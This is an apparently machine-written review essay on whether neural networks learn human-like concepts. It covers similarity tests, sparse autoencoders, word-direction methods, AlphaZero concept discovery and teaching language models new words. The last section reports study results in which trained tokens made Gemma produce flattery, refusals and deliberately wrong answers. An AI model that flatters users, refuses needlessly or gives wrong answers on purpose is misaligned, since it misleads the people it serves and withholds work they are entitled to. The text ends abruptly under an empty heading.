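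After fitting, this layer matches a person who groups these photographs by animal, even though the layer groups them by brightness on its own. A good score after fitting, like a successful probe, shows only that the network contains the relevant information, not that it already groups things that way.

Avitan and Golan tested whether fitting vision models to human choices can identify which model is most like people. They fitted 20 models to 4.5 million choices. The most flexible fit has p² adjustable numbers for a layer of p units, or a million for a layer of 1,000 units. With this fit, several models predicted people's choices almost as well as possible, and no single model was significantly better than the rest.

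They then ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. They used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices that varied as much as people's do, and fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch. The model that had generated the choices should have predicted them best. With a few thousand choices, it did so less than 20% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. With 100,000 choices, it did so less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time.

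One version of CLIP repeatedly came out as the best match for choices that other models had generated. Models were harder to identify when the fit had to change them a great deal, and giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters did not solve the problem. Less flexible fits made the right model easier to identify but predicted people's choices less well. Real experiments are harder still, because the human mind, which produces the choices, is not among the candidates.

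This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks models by how human-like they are after fitting. It matters less for the poor scores Muttenthaler and colleagues found before fitting, which came from the models' own representations. Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on triplets chosen to make the models disagree, since two models that agree on ordinary triplets may differ on these.

### Which groupings match

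Networks match people best when sorting objects into everyday categories, and less well on how those categories relate to each other. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* found the same pattern in similarity ratings. Vision models from the GPT family agreed with people more about pictures from the same category than about pictures from different categories. The early image classifier AlexNet showed a similar gap. In one version, its rank correlation with the human map of the THINGS objects was 0.47 within categories and 0.23 between them, where 1 would mean that both ranked all the pairs identically by similarity.

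Studdiford and colleagues found that language models matched people more closely on furniture and containers than on animals and food. The match was also closer for concrete objects and typical members of a category, and weaker for words with several meanings. A model is therefore more likely to match people in where it places a robin among other objects than in where it places a penguin, a less typical bird. The method also works for less concrete concepts. When the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words, much the same features of the models predicted a good match.

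Networks also agree less with people as the grouping becomes more abstract. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) compared more than 200 networks with macaques, American children and adults, and adults from the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. Each task was to pick the picture that matched a sample, based on what the pictures showed, how regular a shape was, or a relation between the parts of a picture.

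As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices moved further from those of human adults. The networks' internal representations still shared some structure with those of every human group. Larger networks sometimes did better on the geometric and relational tasks, but greater size could also make their groupings by meaning less like people's.

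## What has been found inside language models, and what the methods miss

Odd-one-out tests measure how closely a network's groupings match people's, but they don't show which concepts it has. Researchers have tried to list those concepts by splitting activations into features, mostly in language models. Many of these features correspond to things people have words for. But the methods favour such features, so a long list of human concepts is weak evidence that a model has no others.

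### Why single units mix concepts

Researchers can rarely find a concept by looking at a single unit, which is the simplest place to look. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer reads and updates the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that the individual numbers were no easier to interpret than random directions in the space they define.

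The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A layer with 2,000 units has room for only 2,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to deal with far more kinds of thing than that. It can fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap. This causes few errors as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Suppose a layer with two units stores three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: "dog" at (1, 0), "bridge" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "contract" at (−0.5, −0.87). Unit 1 changes with all three features and unit 2 with two of them, so neither unit stands for a single concept. If the text mentions only a bridge, with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.74). For each feature, someone who knew the three directions could multiply the two activations by that direction's coordinates and add the products. Only "bridge" gives a positive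 result, about 2, while "dog" and "contract" each give about −1.

If "dog" and "bridge" are both active with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The sums are then about 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The two positive sums identify the right features, but at half their true strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), so none of the features can be detected.

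### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from activations collected while the network reads a large amount of text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. It first encodes the activations h as a much longer list z, with one number for each feature:

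z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are adjustable weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This leaves only some of the features active. Many newer versions limit the number directly by keeping only the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero. The autoencoder then decodes z to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of the original activations:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

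L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant λ. The sum stands in for the number of active features, which is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps.

The two-unit layer shows why the penalty is needed. The strengths (0, 2, 0) reproduce the bridge activations exactly, but so do (1, 3, 1), because equal amounts of the three features cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only the bridge feature.

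Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a 2,304-unit layer of Google's Gemma 2 model, and allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active for each token. That is too many features to name by hand, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask another language model to describe what they have in common. They then check whether a model given only the description can pick out the tokens or passages that activate the feature.

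### Concepts a model can put into words

In 2024, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages, so it was not just detecting one English phrase.

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a different method, which starts from words and looks for the matching directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each token t in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction at each layer ℓ:

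v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t, where J_ℓ is the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here u_t is the list of weights the model uses to score token t as a possible output. J_ℓ records how much each number in the last layer changes when a number in layer ℓ changes slightly. The average covers a thousand prompts and all the later positions in each, so v_t is the direction that generally makes the model more likely to produce token t, now or later. An activation pattern that leads to the word "spider" in only one unusual prompt has little effect on the average.

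In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, a swap made the expected new answer the model's top choice 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first and then used it. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

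The same direction can also support several inferences. Swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Having a concept requires, among other things, drawing several inferences from one representation, so the country results are better evidence of a concept than a successful probe would be.

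In another example, the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". It answered "big" in Chinese, while the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. Swapping these for the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" at this stage. The concept may instead belong to no particular language, with an English word as the closest label available to the method. Either way, the concept is not tied to the Chinese word the model produces.

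Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His results appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic commissioned.

### What lies outside the words

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that a small number of these word directions can produce. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. The researchers also split the model's representation of each concept they studied into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation. Yet when they asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, swapping that part for another sport's put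 the new sport among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Most of what a model represents therefore lies outside the part it can readily report, and some of it affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

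In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared among the active word directions. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared among those directions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines. The model must represent length in some other form when it is only writing.

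Even so, little of this is evidence of non-human concepts. In a comparison of the J-space with sparse autoencoder features, most features lay outside the J-space, and these mainly concerned low-level syntax and bookkeeping. People may have no everyday word for "characters left on this line", but anyone who has used a typewriter will understand the concept.

The method can also miss concepts that no single token names, because it has only one direction for each token. Even a familiar concept such as "prompt injection" (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model) shows up as two separate words, and an abstract concept with no short name might be spread thinly over many. At some positions the top words made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether they were noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they had failed to recognise.

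### A network that adds with waves

A model's account of its own methods does not fill this gap. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary cites earlier work at Anthropic in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a much smaller network adds, and the method was not one that people use.

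The network learned addition modulo a prime, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. With modulus 5, 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 5. The network instead represented each number a as a position on a dial with five marks, using the waves cos(2πa/5) and sin(2πa/5) as coordinates. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, or (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288 degrees, or (0.31, −0.95).

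Turning the dial by both angles adds the numbers, and two identities from school trigonometry make this possible using only multiplication and addition:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is (−0.81, 0.59), which is at 144 degrees, the position of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer c as cos(2π(a + b − c)/5), which is highest when c is at the same position as the sum. A second wave that goes round the dial twice as fast widens the gap between the right answer's score and the others.

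| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave going round once | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Wave going round twice | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The extra waves matter more when the modulus is large. Nanda's network used a modulus of 113. At that size, the slowest wave gives the right answer a score of 1 and the answers next to it 0.998, so the network combined several waves of different speeds.

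The network's concept is human by Freiesleben's definition, because mathematicians have long understood rotations and waves and can explain them to others. But nobody adds 3 and 4 by multiplying cosines, so the concept would not count as human if people also had to use it for the same task. The network arguably originated the concept for itself, because its training data contained only sums and their remainders.

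The case also shows how much interpretation relies on what the interpreter knows. A unit whose activation rises and falls as its input increases would probably look like noise to someone who had never studied trigonometry. If a network used a pattern that no mathematician had studied, it would probably look like noise to the researchers too.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If a sparse autoencoder found the features a network really uses, training it twice on the same data should produce the same dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting values. They matched the features of two dictionaries into the most similar pairs overall, and counted a feature as shared if its direction was close to its partner's in both the encoder and the decoder. For Pythia 160M, a small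 model, 42% of features were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were.

More training runs helped only a little. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An older type of autoencoder, which uses the λ penalty rather than keeping the k largest features, gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

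Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that fail to reappear matter much less than the others. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, which means that many unstable features responded to fragments of spelling rather than to meaning. Removing unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

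Even the unstable features were consistent as a group, covering much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary. If a network stores something as a region with several dimensions, each dictionary may divide that region along different directions. A surveyor can likewise describe a field by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west, and neither pair of directions is more correct.

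This answers part of the objection, since a concept the model relies on is unlikely to disappear just because training started from different random numbers. But a concept that occupies a whole region may have no single feature, and a researcher who reads the dictionary one feature at a time could miss it. The reply's evidence also comes mainly from GPT-2, with a dictionary of 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, so unstable features may be more of a problem in larger ones.

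### Labels from random networks

More worryingly, features can be labeled accurately even in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and asked a language model to label the features. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels described the features about as accurately as they did for the trained model. In a control where each token got new random numbers every time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance.

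One likely reason is that a random network still treats the same token in much the same way each time, so a feature can respond to the word "percent" even if the network has learned nothing about percentages. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores missed. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one token or a handful, whatever the layer, while later layers of the trained network had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found that the relations among features were very different in random and trained networks.

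So a good label does not show that training produced the feature. Evidence of a learned concept has to include something that a random network lacks, such as responding to the same thing when it is worded differently. The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets this standard because it responds to both the bridge's name in Japanese and a photograph of the bridge, which a random network would not be expected to do.

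Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, they let each direction turn by no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
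|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted dictionaries learned something, since training could adjust whatever the researchers had not fixed. But the result means a high score on these tests cannot show that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

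The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and others rare, so they could check which ones were recovered. All four dictionary designs they tried explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Real features may be easier to find than these, which had random directions and occurred independently of one another. Still, a dictionary could apparently reconstruct activations well overall and miss most of the rare concepts.

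Even a fully trained dictionary left about 15% of the variation in Gemma's activations unexplained. Some of this is probably noise, but it could also include rare features or concepts that the network does not store as directions. Nobody knows how much of it, if any, consists of concepts unfamiliar to people.

### Matching concepts across models

Researchers checking whether two models share concepts face the same problem twice, because each model has its own dictionary. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that "aligned" has had at least two meanings. In the first, which they call translation, feeding model A's feature strengths into model B's decoder produces B's representation of the same input. In the second, which they call concept consistency, the same input activates the same features to the same degree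 in both dictionaries.

The two-unit layer shows that one kind of alignment can exist without the other. If A describes the bridge as (1, 3, 1) and B describes it as (0, 2, 0), B's decoder turns both descriptions into the same activations. The translation is perfect, but A's description includes a dog and a contract that B's does not. Allowing only a few active features should reduce this ambiguity. But in experiments on artificial and real representations, training for one kind of alignment did not reliably produce the other.

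Dhimoila and colleagues tested their combined alignment score against human judgement. Participants saw pictures that activated a feature in one system, then chose which of two other sets activated the matching feature in another system. The odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for features with high scores as for those with low scores, so people can see some of the agreement that the score measures, at least for features that respond to recognisable images.

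In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the word directions introduced by Gurnee and colleagues, rather than dictionaries, to compare models. They measured how similarly 23 language models from five families arranged the directions for 1,456 English words. The average similarity (CKA) in late layers was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the output weights alone and almost zero when they shuffled the words.

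They then tested whether one model's directions would work in another. They found the rotation that best aligned the two models' directions for some of the words, and applied it to words they had left out. From a Llama model trained only on text, they took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog", rotated it, and added it to the activations of a model processing a photograph of a dog. That model then reported an elephant. The method also worked in image classifiers trained without text, where a rotated direction raised the score of the intended class above almost all the others.

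This is much stronger evidence of a shared concept than a similarity score, because the direction from one model has the expected effect in another. But the image classifiers had learned 1,000 categories that people chose and labelled, so both kinds of model got their categories from people. The comparison also covers only directions that correspond to an English word or a class name, so two models could match on all of these and differ completely on everything else.

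### Features described in human words

The same bias affects most of the research on features, because researchers describe features in human language. If a network has a concept that no person has, the description may predict the feature's activations so badly that researchers dismiss the feature as noise. In one of Paulo and Belrose's tests, labels scored an average of 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Some of the low-scoring features may be meaningless, others may combine several human concepts, and a few may be consistent in a way that nobody has a word for, but researchers cannot tell which are which from the score alone.

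The feature may instead get a familiar name that is wrong. Suppose a feature responds only to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, such as 2, 7 and 12. A language model might label it "numbers", and the label would score well if few of the test passages contained other numbers. A better test would include passages with 3, 8 and 13, but people would not know to include such cases if they had not noticed the pattern. Coining a new word for the feature would not help until someone noticed that the old label was wrong.

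In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can interpret features. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models and analysed responses from 377 participants. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heat maps of where it responded, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new image where they thought the feature would respond. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

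| Model | What it learned from | Location score (chance is 50) | Confidence in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

All four newer, general-purpose models had less readable features than ViT-B, an older type of classifier of about the same size. Training on human labels may push a network towards features people find familiar. But this can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP learned from human captions and scored poorly, while DINOv3, which learned without captions or labels, did almost exactly as well as CLIP.

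A model's performance on other tasks did not predict how readable its features were. Features were easier to read in models where they responded to small, compact areas of an image, and in models that arranged broad categories much as people do. With only six models, these patterns are tentative. A feature may also be hard to read because it responds to a large area, even if people know the concept. For example, a feature for "foggy weather" might respond across a whole photograph and leave people unsure where to click.

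Participants were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, even though DINOv2 had the lowest location score and independent descriptions of its features agreed with each other least. A person could easily make the same mistake with a feature that corresponds to no human concept, by seeing something familiar in the nine images and naming that instead.

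## Whether people can learn and name a network's concepts

Testing whether people can study examples of a network's concept and then apply it to new cases is stricter than asking them to name a feature from a few images. Chess suits this test because people have analysed the game for centuries, so it is fairly clear which ideas they already have. There is also a strong program to study, AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built and which became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier networks with human-like concepts had learned from human data and could have picked up the concepts there. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no human games.

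### Human concepts in a self-taught player

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates the likely result and how promising each move is. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and tends to find better moves than the network would on its own. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the result of the game, and the improved network then plays more games.

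McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes to look for human chess concepts in the network. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program that scores positions using rules its programmers wrote. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They took positions from 100,000 human games and tested every layer at many points in training. As controls, they ran the same probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from either control.

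In the peer-reviewed version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) reported that the probes for many of the concepts did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then improved quickly. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material (the total value of a player's pieces) and space began to matter by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility mattered only after 8,000, and not much until 32,000. By 128,000 steps the relative values of the pieces were close to those that beginners learn.

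Games between versions of the network saved during training supported a similar conclusion. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied the games before he saw the other results, and thought the weaker version had only a crude understanding of material.

This is better evidence of convergence than agreement between networks trained on the internet. But AlphaZero and human players share the same rules and goal, and any player probably has to learn that a queen is worth more than a pawn to win at chess. The finding may not extend to areas where the goal is less clear.

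AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. In one common opening, Black has two replies that many players consider equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two other runs gave the second reply a probability nearly as high.

The probes recovered the human concepts only partly, and some of their errors had a pattern. In each of the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. AlphaZero's network seems to account for such captures in advance, while Stockfish handles them through search. So the network's concept of a good position was close to Stockfish's but not quite the same.

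Probe accuracy also typically stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 main layers. The later layers may have been choosing a move, or computing something that was not on the researchers' list. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into components without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the components in the later layers. They did not intervene on the activations, so the study cannot show which human concepts the network uses.

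Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a sharper decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", which is possible, but the network may not need to keep a concept in an easily readable form once it has used it to pick a move.

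### Finding a concept without a label

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had but people lacked, and then teach them to people. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.

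For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a concept explains the preference, the concept should be more present in the chosen line than in a rejected one. They therefore looked for the vector v that minimises

‖v‖₁, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after move t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. A vector of all zeros would also meet this condition, so a working version must require some gap between the two scores.

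Suppose a layer has two units and each line is two moves long.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| After move 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |

If the gap must be at least 1, v = (1, 0) works because it puts the chosen line ahead by 1 and then by 2. The vector (1, −1) also works, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 2 instead of 1, so the method selects (1, 0) over it.

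A real layer has thousands of units, so many vectors fit a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down by adding rejected lines that branched off later in the plan. They skipped pairs that AlphaZero rated almost equally, since the choice between those lines could be arbitrary. When a plan worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They then searched for other positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. These positions, called prototypes, serve as examples of the concept, and each can be used as a puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

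### Two filters

A vector found in this way might represent a familiar idea, or a quirk of a single position. Schut and colleagues first filtered the vectors by whether a weaker network could learn from them. For each concept, they used as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

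Students that trained on a concept's prototypes learned to solve new examples faster than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, they also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was general chess skill rather than the concept.

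The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of either kind:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

The errors are squared distances. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The human direction can be used to reconstruct the 3 but not the 4, so its error is 4² = 16. AlphaZero's direction can be used to reconstruct the 4 but not the 3, so its error is 3² = 9. The novelty score is the difference, 16 − 9 = 7. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had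 passed the first filter, leaving 17 or 18 out of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty score depends on what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because it takes too long to calculate in a timed game. The evidence that AlphaZero has extra concepts is also indirect. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 from human games. Schut and colleagues used this count as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but a direction that appears only in AlphaZero's games need not be a concept.

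### The grandmaster study

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
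|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the smallest gain was one puzzle. Each player had different concepts, so only one person tested each of the 13 concepts. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes.

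Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two, with a total gain of 11 puzzles, so a standard error calculated across the concepts has to be at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, rather than the seven that the published figures imply.

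The study had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared concept prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught networks, but not when they taught people. The grandmasters might have improved just as much after studying any set of surprising AlphaZero moves. After one round of solutions, they knew that the natural move was often wrong, and they may have searched harder for strange ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas for a living. The second set of puzzles could also have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

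### A new concept or a new weighting

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, this lets White give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing.

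Every part of this plan is familiar to chess players, including provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen. The grandmaster was surprised to see them combined, and to see the combination work in a position where it goes against the usual principles. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues speculate that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant, how it weights them and how it combines them. For example, it puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. They count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as "superhuman knowledge", so they could find such knowledge in AlphaZero without finding a new concept.

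On this evidence, the grandmasters more likely learned to weigh and combine old concepts in new ways. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. When they mapped how the concept relates to labelled ones, they linked it to "space" and "recapture", which players already know. A grandmaster who had only learned to worry less about material would also have solved more puzzles.

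The line between a combination of existing concepts and a new concept is not sharp. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, combines "attack" and "two", but players have a word for it and look for it in every game. AlphaZero's combinations could become concepts in the same way if players learned to recognise where they apply. Researchers could test this by mixing a concept's prototypes with similar positions in which the plan fails. Players who had learned the concept would use the plan only where it works, while those who had just become bolder would try it in both kinds of position.

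### Teaching a language model a new word

The grandmasters learned from puzzles, so nobody had to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. Researchers can also give a language model a new word and ask it what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added one new token to the vocabulary and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". They then trained it on 2,100 examples, each with an ordinary question, a request for the new kind of answer, and a response of that kind, such as one only a sentence long. Training adjusted the new embedding to make these responses more likely than the model's usual ones, and left every other number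 in the model unchanged. The new token can therefore only elicit abilities the model already had.

After training, the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the new word, or for a longer description of it. The model had never seen a description of the concept, so its answers could have been pure invention. To check them, the researchers put the synonym or description in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation, and the score is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

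(score with the replacement − usual score) / (score in the training examples − usual score)

In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, one of the synonyms Gemma gave was "lack". The researchers thought this was a mistake, but when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and those examples. When asked this way for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to four.

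Hewitt and colleagues call words like this "machine-only synonyms" because they act as equivalents for the model but look odd or unrelated to people. They then tested seven concepts more systematically.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
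| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers, and the descriptions were often nearly as good. Single synonyms were much weaker. Some also resembled the word whose embedding was the starting point for training. The new word for flattery started from "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled". The one for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The new words probably kept some of the starting words' meaning, so the synonyms partly reflect those starting words.

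### What the descriptions establish

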